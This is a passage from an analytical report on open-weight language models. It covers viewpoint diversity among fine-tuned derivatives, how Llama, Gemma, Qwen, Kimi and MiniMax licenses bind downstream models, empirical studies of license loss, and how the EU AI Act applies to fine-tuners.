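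Critics can answer that being able to steer a model matters only if someone does it well. Zhang and colleagues' instruction left the choice of values to the models, and 40 percent of the sets of four answers, on average across the models tested, still contained no traditional one. A community that relies on such data gets the base model's impression of its beliefs. To avoid that, its members would have to write their own examples on a wide range of subjects, which costs much more than two dollars.

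### The case that little pluralism remains

Skeptics see three problems that reinforce each other. Most fine-tuners don't change a model's outlook, so thousands of derivatives inherit its defaults. The few models with a different outlook have small audiences. And many fine-tuners train on synthetic data, or text generated by other models, which can give derivatives of different bases the same habits. For example, any model trained on WildChat can pick up GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides. Jiang and colleagues suggest that synthetic data may be one reason models from different companies write alike, but they didn't test this.

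According to Hugging Face's spring review, engagement with an open model peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a religious group spends a year preparing a model, most users may have moved on to newer bases by the time it is ready. The group can reuse its training examples on a newer base, but it has to test and publish the result again.

Defenders of the ecosystem have a good reply to the objection that some fine-tunes are little used. Hugging Face notes that specialized communities often keep using and adapting their models even when downloads are modest. One download can serve a whole school or congregation. A minority viewpoint doesn't need a mass audience. People who know about a dissenting model and still prefer a mainstream one are exercising the choice that pluralism is supposed to give them.

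This reply does less to explain why dissenting models have so few users. In the Community Alignment survey, 59 percent of people's scores lay outside the area that the models' English answers covered. Many people picked answers with a different outlook when shown them at no extra effort. Low use therefore probably reflects the difficulty of finding and running such models as well as satisfaction with the popular ones.

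On present evidence, supporters of a single base are right that fine-tuners can make models with strongly opposed views, but skeptics describe more accurately what most users get. It is still unclear whether a well-made viewpoint model differs from other fine-tunes of the same base across all everyday questions, or only on the subjects its makers thought of.

### A measurement that would decide between them

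A useful test would measure both how much models differ and how much people use them. Rao's quadratic entropy, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to compare metaphors, can do this:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is model i's share of all use, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the answers of models i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q is the average distance between the models that two randomly chosen users would get. In the earlier example, 990 models are at one pole and ten are at the other, with a distance of 1 between the poles. If people use every model equally, Q is about 0.02. If the ten models receive a quarter of all use, Q rises to 0.375.

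Researchers could calculate Q for derivatives of one base, then for derivatives of several, using questions that none of the fine-tuners trained on. They would do this twice, first weighting the models equally to measure what is available, then weighting them by use. If derivatives of a single base differed about as much as people do on these questions, one base would be enough to supply a wide range of viewpoints. If Q were low for one base but higher for several, the choice of base would matter. If Q were high with equal weights but low when weighted by use, models with different viewpoints would exist but few people would be using them.

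Much of the human data for this test already exists, because Zhang and colleagues published their 60 prompts and surveyed people in five countries. Someone would need to give the same prompts to a few hundred community fine-tunes, including political and religious ones, in place of the original study's 21 models. Weighting the models by use would be harder, since download counts don't show how many people talk to a model or what they ask it.

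## How acceptable-use policies bind derivative models

A group that retrains a model needs permission to publish the result. Permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 give that permission with few conditions. Meta's licenses for Llama and Google's terms for its older Gemma models add acceptable-use policies, which are binding lists of forbidden uses. Both companies also require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the original terms. The policies permit nearly any political or religious viewpoint. However, people often drop the terms when they build on one another's models, and courts might not enforce them.

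### The Llama Community License

Meta issues a new license with each Llama release. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) has nearly the same clauses as the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). Both let people use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free. People accept the terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model, so the license is also meant to bind anyone who gets the weights from a third party.

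Anyone who distributes the model, a derivative, or a product that contains either one has to

- include a copy of the license,
- keep a text file with Meta's copyright notice, and
- display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the documentation.

A new model made with Llama must have a name that begins with "Llama", as Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B and Llama-3.1-Carballo do. This rule applies even if the new model contains no Llama weights. A developer who trains a Qwen model on Llama 4's outputs and publishes it must begin its name with "Llama", so anyone who guesses ancestry from names would put it in the wrong family.

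The Llama 2 license, which AboutCode reproduces in its license database, forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. A line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows that Llama 3 had a similar ban and that Meta removed it in Llama 3.1. Llama 2 and Llama 3 keep their original licenses, so the bans still apply to them.

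A company must ask Meta for a license, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before a Llama version came out. Fortune (2023) described this clause in the Llama 2 license as a move to lock out rivals. The count happens once per version, so a company that grows past the limit later can keep using the models it already has. Volunteer fine-tuners will never reach the limit, but they can't give a company above it the right to use their derivatives. The limit doesn't apply to someone who receives Llama inside a finished product for end users.

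The license makes Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. Besides forbidding certain uses, the policy denies the license's basic rights over multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so a volunteer in France has no license to fine-tune either of them. End users in Europe may still use a product or service that contains one. The policy doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned model that someone downloads and runs at home counts as such a product.

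Between Meta and a fine-tuner, the fine-tuner owns the changes they make to Llama. This ownership has limited value because Meta can end the license after any breach, and the fine-tuner must then delete Llama and stop using it. The license also ends if a user sues anyone, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) points out that earlier such clauses concerned patents, which few people hold, while Llama's covers copyright, which a huge number of people could claim. A newspaper that built an assistant on Llama would lose its license if it sued Meta for training Llama on its articles.

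### OpenRAIL and the Gemma terms

Use restrictions in model licenses are older than Llama 2. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes the Responsible AI License (RAIL) framework, created by Contractor and colleagues, as adding bans on uses such as surveillance or misinformation to an open-source license. The OpenRAIL licenses come from this framework. They pass their restrictions on to derivative models through the same mechanism as copyleft software licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to keep it under the same terms.

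In September 2022, only 0.54 percent of model repositories on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL license, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that by April 2025, machine-learning licenses, which include OpenRAIL and Llama's, covered 114,797 models, or about 7 percent of all models on the site.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are stricter than Llama's license about what a distributor must pass on. The April 2026 version covers only a list of older models, because Gemma 4 has its own license. Anyone who distributes one of these models or a derivative, including through a website or programming interface, must write Google's use restrictions into their own terms as an enforceable provision and tell recipients that the restrictions apply. They must also supply Google's terms and mark the files they changed. Llama's license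 requires a distributor to supply a copy of Meta's terms, but not to write the restrictions into a separate agreement.

Gemma's definition of a derivative is also broader than usual. Besides modified versions, it includes any model trained on Gemma's weights, internal representations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". A model distilled from Gemma's synthetic text is therefore a derivative, even if it has another company's weights. The purpose condition leaves some cases unclear: a small model trained to imitate Gemma clearly qualifies, but one trained on a large dataset that includes a few thousand Gemma answers may not.

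Google doesn't count Gemma's outputs as derivatives and claims no rights in them, so a user can apparently publish a file of Gemma's answers without attaching the Gemma terms. Someone else who distills a model from that file may then create a derivative, as Google defines it, without having agreed to those terms.

Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use of Gemma or its derivatives that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It could cut off a service it hosts, but the terms provide no way to disable a file on someone's laptop. If Google ends a fine-tuner's license, the fine-tuner must delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives in their possession. Google may also update the list of forbidden uses, so a derivative that followed the rules when it was released might break them later.

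### Four people and one Llama model

Suppose Ana fine-tunes Llama 3.2 3B on Catholic teaching and publishes the result. Ben merges her model with another person's fine-tune of the same base, made for Italian law. Carla quantizes the merged model and uploads it again, and David runs her version on his laptop.

| Person | Duties to Meta | Duties to others in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Follow the use policy; supply the license, notice, "Built with Llama" label and name | None |
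| Ben | The same as Ana | Any terms that Ana and the other fine-tuner added |
| Carla | The same as Ana | Any terms that the earlier developers added |
| David | Follow the use policy | Any added terms that limit how he uses the model |

Each of them gets a license directly from Meta. The license is non-transferable, so Ana can't hand her rights to Ben, who accepts Meta's terms himself when he uses the weights. If Meta ended Ana's license because she broke a rule, Ben's wouldn't automatically end under the license text. All four also promise to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from their own use or distribution of the model, which could be expensive for a volunteer.

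Fine-tuners may add terms for their own changes, such as a ban on commercial use. Someone who uses the work of two fine-tuners would then have to satisfy both sets of terms, which is impossible if they conflict. The Llama license doesn't settle such disputes, since it deals only with ownership between each person and Meta.

With an older Gemma model, Ana would have to include Google's restrictions in her own terms. Ben would then owe compliance to both Ana and Google, Carla to Ben and Google, and David to Carla and Google. More people would therefore have grounds to complain about a forbidden use, at least on paper.

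The chain is easiest to break at Carla's step. If she leaves out the license, David might download the model without learning that any policy applies. Meta's wording binds him once he uses the weights, but a court might ask whether he had a fair chance to see the terms. Some people who repackage models do pass on the terms. For example, one quantized version of Llama 2 on Hugging Face includes the full *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023).

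It is also unclear how much Ana has to do to prevent David from using her model in prohibited ways. The Llama 4 policy forbids people to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, in certain ways. Ana can supply the license with her model, but after David downloads a copy she can't watch what he does with it.

### Which forbidden uses concern opinions

Most entries in the two policies concern conduct, regardless of the user's opinions. Both forbid fraud, spam, malware, impersonation, misuse of private information and unlicensed professional practice. Llama's also covers military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs and insurance. The table shows the entries most likely to affect viewpoints.

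| Subject | Llama 4 | Older Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | No rule | No rule |
| False claims | Bans creating or promoting disinformation | Bans content intended to misinform or mislead |
| Hatred | Bans harassment and unlawful discrimination | Bans content that promotes or encourages hatred |
| Sexual content | Bans solicitation, exploitation and illegal distribution to minors | Bans explicit content, except for artistic, educational, scientific or documentary purposes |
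| Violence and self-harm | Bans promoting activities that risk death or injury | Bans promoting violence, extremism or self-harm |
| Safety measures | Bans removing or circumventing them | Bans circumventing safety filters |

A political party may train Llama or Gemma to argue for its program. It may not run the Llama version behind fake accounts, because Meta's policy forbids fake engagement and presenting the model's output as human. Disinformation is more contested, but both policies tie it to intent. Llama's rule appears under a ban on intentionally deceiving others, and Gemma's covers content generated "to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". A group that spreads a mistaken belief about vaccines that it sincerely holds seems to break neither rule.

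Gemma's rule on hatred has no such condition. Some readers would call a conservative church's teaching on homosexuality or a militant atheist's attack on religion hateful, while others would call either a legitimate opinion. Google would be the first to decide whether a model had broken the terms. Llama's policy is narrower, since it prohibits harassment and discrimination in areas such as employment and housing but has no general rule on hateful content.

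Gemma's policy lists sexual chatbots as an example of what it forbids, though a novelist might rely on its artistic exception. Llama's policy has no general ban on sexual material for adults, so whether developers may build a sexual chatbot depends on which base model they choose.

The Llama ban on promoting dangerous activities concerns planning and developing activities that endanger people, so a more natural reading does not cover policy debates. Read broadly, however, the ban could affect opinions, because its examples include guns, controlled drugs and suicide. A model that argued for legalizing drugs or assisted dying might then appear to promote them.

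The bans on circumventing safety measures may matter more to fine-tuners, because the refusals a company trains into a model reflect its judgments about what the model should discuss. Someone who trains an instruct model to stop refusing questions about abortion may be breaking Meta's policy even if every new answer is harmless. The Hermes 3 team avoided much of this problem by starting from Llama's base models, which have no trained refusals to remove. It is uncertain whether Meta would treat the two cases differently.

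These policies would prevent few of the religious and political models that a pluralistic ecosystem needs. They restrict viewpoints mainly in borderline cases, and mostly because their wording is vague. A university or church that consults a lawyer may avoid anything close to a borderline case, while an anonymous developer may never read the policy.

### How often the terms disappear

Several studies have checked whether license terms survive as people build on a model. The most relevant to fine-tuners is *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, by Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026). They studied 317,133 models on Hugging Face and traced chains of parent and child models with license labels. They found that 34.8 percent of the license patterns in these chains were incompatible. In 44.7 percent of the incompatible cases, the license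 changed from non-commercial to commercial, which was the most common problem. Another 19.3 percent went from a license with AI-specific restrictions to one without them.

More than half of license labels were missing. Ajibode and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of chains they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of incompatible chains rose only to 36.8 percent. However, a predicted label is an estimate and doesn't establish which license the uploader granted.

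*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licenses drift toward permissive and copyleft terms as models are derived from one another, even though some licenses, such as Gemma's, require derivatives to pass on their use restrictions. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the software supply chains in its sample. Conflicts between models and their base models mainly involved permissive licenses and AI-specific ones such as Llama 2's and OpenRAIL.

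License terms seem to be lost far more often at the next step, when developers put models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that load popular Hugging Face models. They judged that 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between a model and a project violated the model's license. In 84.9 percent of these violations, the model had a machine-learning license and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of projects using a model with a machine-learning license kept that kind of license.

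The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how researchers define a violation. Jewitt and colleagues repeated the test with two other sets of compatibility rules and found rates of 1.1 and 3.2 percent. They consider both sets inadequate because neither covers the special restrictions in AI licenses.

A project's label also can't prove that its developer broke the terms. Llama's license lets developers choose any license for their own code, as long as they include Meta's terms when they distribute the model. Many programs don't distribute the weights. They contain only a model's name and an instruction to download it from Hugging Face, so the person who runs the program gets the weights, with any license, from the original page. The 0.4 percent figure shows that the restrictions rarely appear on the label, where other developers would look for them, but the share of projects that break the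 terms is probably lower than 99.6 percent.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same group, found a higher survival rate. It followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. When all three had a recognized license, machine-learning terms survived 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application, and 77.9 percent of such steps ended with a permissive license. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a license with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known license dropped that license. The sample includes only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face, so it isn't typical of the whole site.

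Developers neglect permissive terms too. Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses mainly require distributors to keep the license text and copyright notices. Yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 95.8 percent of the permissively labeled models it examined lacked the full license text, and that only 5.75 percent of applications kept a model's notices when the model supplied them properly. Developers may therefore drop Llama's terms more often out of habit or ignorance than out of objection to them.

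### The case against enforceability

Even a clear breach may have no legal consequence. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of these terms are probably unenforceable, partly because model weights may not be protected by copyright. American copyright law protects works by human authors, but an automated training process sets the weights. If nobody holds copyright in them, copying them needs no permission, and ignoring the license's conditions isn't copyright infringement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

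The company could still sue for breach of contract, but that claim is weaker. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so David would have a good defense if Carla had left the license out. The company would also normally have to show its losses from the breach, and a free model earns no license fees to lose. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override state contract claims that would recreate copyright. They think laws against computer intrusion or breaking digital locks would offer limited help. They expect bans on training competing models to be even harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses.

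Henderson and Lemley also argue that courts should refuse to enforce many of these terms because they discourage good-faith research, restrict competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. In a passage that the law blog SpicyIP (2025) quotes, they see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies that defend their own training on public data as fair use but forbid others to train on their models' output. They acknowledge that developers would then have fewer ways to prevent dangerous misuse, and propose that legislatures, rather than companies, decide which uses of AI are unacceptable.

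Supporters of the licenses can compare them to software licenses, but it is disputed whether copyright protects weights as it protects source code, which people write. Jewitt and colleagues argue in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that courts have treated open-source license conditions as enforceable, and that applications depend on models as they depend on other software. Courts accept that copyright protects source code, and the comparison assumes that it protects weights too. Meta has a stronger claim over the program code it distributes with Llama, because people wrote it, but a fine-tuner can avoid most of that code by running the weights in other software.

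Trade-secret law offers another possible basis. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal newsletter, argues that someone who knowingly breaks an accepted ban on distillation loses the usual freedom to reverse-engineer a product. The argument concerns models accessed through a company's online service. It is much harder to apply to Llama or Gemma, since a company can hardly call weights secret after letting the public download them.

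Other legal scholars look at the effects of these contracts, whether or not a court would enforce them. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, treats contracts as a workaround that lets companies control what others learn from AI systems, and proposes a framework for courts to apply. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, would void problematic terms and penalize companies for accumulating unenforceable ones. A penalty would make sense if such terms deter people who don't know they could ignore them, and community developers may not know, since they seldom have a lawyer.

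### Enforcement against fine-tuners

Henderson and Lemley found that AI companies had suspended some users' accounts for breaking their terms but hadn't sought damages or a court order. Suspending an account doesn't stop anyone from running a model they have already downloaded. Meta's policy gives an email address for reporting violations, but there is no well-known lawsuit by Meta or Google against a volunteer fine-tuner.

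In the clearest documented case, Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including one fine-tuned to imitate his singing. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face staff decided that the singing model clearly served political purposes, which were forbidden by a custom license on one of the components it descended from.

This case shows that a flow-down rule can lead to a derivative being taken down without a lawsuit. It also shows that a license ban on political use, which the Llama and Gemma policies do not contain, can directly restrict viewpoints. The fine-tuner could have kept using any local copy, but lost the main place where others would find the model.

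Cloud companies can also press users to comply. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licenses and use policies for models on its service, including several Llama versions, and makes customers responsible for following them. A school that runs a fine-tuned Llama there has to satisfy Databricks as well as Meta. Deleting a model's license label may not hide its origin from a determined company, because provenance tests can often identify the base model. Qiu and colleagues present their test as a screening step before experts check manually.

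## The move to Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses, and the exceptions

Many of the models that fine-tuners now build on have no acceptable-use policy. Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Mistral AI have released models under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses, and Google has done so since April 2026. In 2026, however, three Chinese developers attached commercial conditions to some of their large models. Most of these conditions target companies that sell access to a model, but they also affect who can host or sell a community derivative.

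### What the two licenses grant

The MIT license fits on half a page. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the licensed material, as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice and the license text.

Apache 2.0 grants the same freedoms in more detail. People who distribute a modified version have to include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. They can put their own terms on their changes or on the derivative as a whole. A university can publish a Qwen derivative under a stricter license, and a company can sell one without publishing the weights. The original model stays available under Apache terms.

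Under Apache 2.0, contributors also license any patents that their contributions necessarily use, but a user who claims in court that the work infringes a patent loses this patent license. MIT doesn't mention patents, so a user would have to argue that its general permission includes them.

Unlike Llama's license, Apache 2.0 doesn't end if a user sues over copyright, so a newspaper could sue Alibaba for training on its articles and keep using a Qwen model.

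The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so a company can't add forbidden uses to a version it has already released. Google can do this with the older Gemma models. Fine-tuners also have less reason to worry about whether copyright protects weights, because the license gives them permission if it does.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses apply only to the files a company publishes, so they don't entitle anyone to the training data, the filters or the intermediate checkpoints. The company can still keep its next base model private or release it on other terms. Apache 2.0 also doesn't grant trademark rights, so a fine-tuner can state that a model derives from Qwen but can't market it under Alibaba's brand.

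A permissive license can't remove terms that come from a parent model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, but Meta's license still covers the smaller R1 models built on Llama.

### How the main families changed their licenses

| Date | Model | License |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | MIT |
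| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | MIT |

Not all the companies moved steadily toward permissive terms. Mistral AI started with Apache 2.0 but put Mistral Large 2 under a research license in July 2024. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Small 3 in January 2025 and used it for the much larger Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

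Alibaba first released Qwen under custom terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires companies to request a license if they use the model commercially in a product with more than 100 million monthly users, compared with 700 million for Llama. With Qwen2 in June 2024, Alibaba moved every size except the largest to Apache 2.0. In Qwen2.5, the 72-billion-parameter model kept a custom license and the 3-billion-parameter model was limited to noncommercial use, so a volunteer could sell a fine-tune of the 1.5-billion or 7-billion model but not of the 3-billion one. Alibaba released every size of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0.

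The Qwen3.5 models that Alibaba released in late February 2026 also use the Apache 2.0 license, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*. Alibaba's choice of license matters more to fine-tuners than any other company's because they build on Qwen most often.

DeepSeek released V3, its previous large model, under a license with use restrictions, but dropped them for R1. In a short usage policy added to gpt-oss, OpenAI asks users to follow the law. Google made the largest change, because Gemma 4 has no forbidden uses or duties to pass license terms on to downstream users, both of which still apply to earlier Gemma models.

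The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license in mid-June 2026. According to The National Law Review, evaluators at the U.S. standards agency NIST judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. Permissive licenses were therefore not limited to small or outdated models.

### New conditions on large models

The first exception was mild. Moonshot AI (2025) released Kimi K2 under what it called a modified MIT license, which added only the condition that a company display "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The software developer Simon Willison, who calls the license "janky", quotes the clause in a 2026 post, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

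Later licenses went further, as the table shows. "Selling access" means letting customers run a model on the seller's computers, which the licenses call Model as a Service.

| Model | Who needs the developer's agreement | Who must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Anyone using it commercially | Anyone using it commercially |
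| Kimi K3 | Companies selling access, with revenue above $20 million over 12 months | Similar to K2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies selling access or a work assistant, with revenue above $50 million over 12 months | Same thresholds as K2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Companies selling access or a work assistant, whatever their revenue | Same thresholds as K2 |

Moonshot AI released the weights of K3 in July 2026 and no longer described the license as modified MIT. The license's $20 million revenue limit applies to everything a company and its affiliates earn, not just income from Kimi. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the limit "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally for free.

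Xataka's *Los modelos abiertos de IA de China* points out that requiring a signed contract before selling a service conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Willison credits Moonshot AI for consistently calling K3 "open weight" instead of open source.

### MiniMax's ban on unauthorized commercial use

MiniMax's license for M2.7 (2026) is the most restrictive of these for small developers. It has MIT-style terms for noncommercial use but requires written authorization for any commercial use, which it expressly defines to include deploying a fine-tuned version for a commercial purpose.

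The license for MiniMax's M2.7 lets a volunteer fine-tune the model on Catholic teaching and give the result away. Anyone who charges for access to the fine-tuned model needs MiniMax's permission, however few subscribers they have. The license expressly allows universities and nonprofits to use M2.7 for noncommercial research and education.

MiniMax also added bans on military use, false information intended to cause harm, and the promotion of discrimination or hate speech on grounds such as religion and sexual orientation. A religious group would have to judge whether MiniMax might consider its moral teaching discriminatory, the same problem it would have faced with an older Gemma model.

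According to takoekino.pro's *Бесплатный Qwen умер* (2026), MiniMax said it wanted to prevent hosting companies from offering degraded versions under its name. This worry is plausible because heavy quantization can make a model worse without users knowing why. But the license MiniMax chose also restricts fine-tuners who host nothing for others. A license could instead require hosts to meet a quality standard or use another name.

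### Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8

In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a Max-class model, its largest type, for the first time. According to Qwen, this 2.4-trillion-parameter model was released on August 12, and the 27-billion-parameter version, which has an ordinary Apache 2.0 license, on August 14.

The larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, has a custom license. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the license resembles MIT but requires attribution from very large products and a separate license for the biggest hosts and coding assistants. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that internal use needs no separate license.

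Before the release, Reuters' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* reported that Alibaba would ask major commercial users for a share of revenue. Its two unnamed sources said the rate was still under discussion. One said Moonshot AI's share for Kimi K3 was up to 30 percent. Neither account of the published Qwen license mentions a percentage, so the price probably depends on each negotiation.

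Alibaba used stricter terms for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it released early so that developers could prepare for the Qwen4 family, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next*. The copy of the license on Qwen's Hugging Face page requires hosts and work-assistant companies, whatever their revenue, to get a separate license before they use the model or a derivative commercially.

It is unclear how the definitions apply to some community projects. Suppose a small publisher fine-tunes Flash-Next on Catholic teaching and charges subscribers to chat with it. The assistant isn't a "work assistant", because the license's definition of that term excludes products designed mainly for subjects other than coding and office work. It could still count as Model as a Service, which means giving others access in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training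 data".

Subscribers control the inputs in that they type the questions, but the definition's examples, programming interfaces and hosted endpoints, suggest that Alibaba had developers in mind. The publisher would have to ask Alibaba or accept some risk. A parish that offered the same assistant for free would probably not need a separate license, since the requirement applies only to commercial purposes.

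Flash-Next's license requires users to obey the law and respect other people's intellectual property, but it doesn't list forbidden opinions or subjects. It could still reduce access to unusual models. Few volunteers own hardware that can run a model with well over 100 billion parameters, so most would need a host. If hosts need Alibaba's agreement to offer derivatives, they may carry only the popular ones.

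### Why companies loosened some terms and tightened others

Companies that give away weights are competing for developers. According to Interconnected, Moonshot AI's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Permissive terms also seem to have helped Qwen. Developers who already know Apache 2.0 don't have to study a new license for each model.

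Complaints about custom terms probably added to the pressure. Before posting Flash-Next's license on its Hugging Face page, a user asked why it wasn't Apache 2.0. Such comments show that developers were irritated, but not that any company changed its license in response.

The tighter terms are easier to explain, because training a large model is expensive and the MIT license lets a hosting company sell access to it without paying the developer. Moonshot AI also had too little computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted K3, and paused new sign-ups after the launch. A hosting contract lets other companies meet that demand and gives Moonshot part of the income.

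Hosts seem willing to pay. The head of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed to Reuters that the company had a commercial agreement with Moonshot AI. When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, most at about Moonshot's own price.

eWeek interprets Alibaba's two licenses as a sales strategy. Developers build on the free 27-billion-parameter model, and the successful ones later need the larger model and have to pay. This is the outlet's interpretation, not Alibaba's stated plan, but it would explain why the company kept Apache 2.0 for the size volunteers can use. Charging them would bring in little money and make Qwen less attractive.

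Contracts also create new legal risks. Interconnected argues that the U.S. government could block a commercial agreement with a Chinese company more easily than it could ban the use of freely downloaded weights. If it blocked such agreements, American hosts might have to stop offering K3 and its derivatives, though people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

Permissive licenses don't protect users from government restrictions, since a developer can waive only its own rights. The National Law Review warns companies subject to U.S. export controls that some ways of working with a Chinese model can break those rules. It adds that national projects built on American or Chinese base models inherit those models' legal risks.

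Hosted access may come with more restrictions than the weights. Databricks forbids customers from using its hosted Kimi models, or their outputs, to train a competing model, but Kimi K2's license has no such ban. A volunteer who wants to distill a Kimi model therefore has more freedom with downloaded weights, if they can find enough hardware to run them.

### Which licenses earn the EU exemption

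The European Union's AI Act gives developers another reason to choose Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include nearly all the corporate base models that fine-tuners use. But providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

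Model providers still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a public summary of their training data. The summary gives fine-tuners some information about a model's sources, but far less than they would need to check how well the model covers a particular religion or political tradition.

To qualify, a license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use, set limits based on user numbers, or require a separate commercial license for certain uses. A license may require attribution and include proportionate safety restrictions.

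Apache 2.0 and MIT meet the license requirement. Llama's license doesn't, because of its 700-million-user limit, and neither do the terms for M2.7, K3 and the two large Qwen3.8 models. Kimi K2 is a closer case, since its license only requires large companies to display a name. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts could disagree.

The exemption is less useful to developers of the largest models because it doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens, its training would reach 10²⁵ operations at about 17.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. If it used more than 17.5 trillion, the model wouldn't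 have qualified for the exemption even with an Apache license, so Alibaba would have lost nothing under this rule by adding commercial terms.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission's guidelines set a high threshold for treating volunteers who publish fine-tunes in Europe as providers. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations that went into training the original. Even then, their duties, such as documenting the new training data, cover only the modification.

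The table compares three training runs with this threshold, assuming that Meta trained each original on 15 trillion tokens.

| Run | Operations | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B, SFT | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 billion new tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.7% |
| LatamGPT 70B, 297 billion new tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2% |

A developer who trained all the weights of either Llama model would need about 5 trillion new tokens to pass the one-third threshold, and almost no community project uses close to that many.

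The guidelines set a different threshold when the modifier doesn't know, and can't estimate, how many computing operations were used to train the original model. Unless the original has systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. An 8-billion-parameter model would reach it after training on roughly 700 billion new tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model after roughly 80 billion. A project as large as LatamGPT would use nearly four times the threshold.

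Regional projects therefore have a practical reason to prefer developers who disclose how much text they trained on, even if another company offers a more permissive license. Either rule is unlikely to affect ordinary fine-tuners, because reaching even the lower threshold would take about 65,000 GPU-hours and cost about $190,000 at the speed and price of the Hermes run.

### Whether permissive terms widen viewpoints

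Permissive licenses mainly lower legal risk. The Llama and older Gemma policies already allowed most political and religious models, so removing those policies allows few additional viewpoints. Under a permissive license, fine-tuners still have to find training examples and users, and their models still inherit defaults from the base model.

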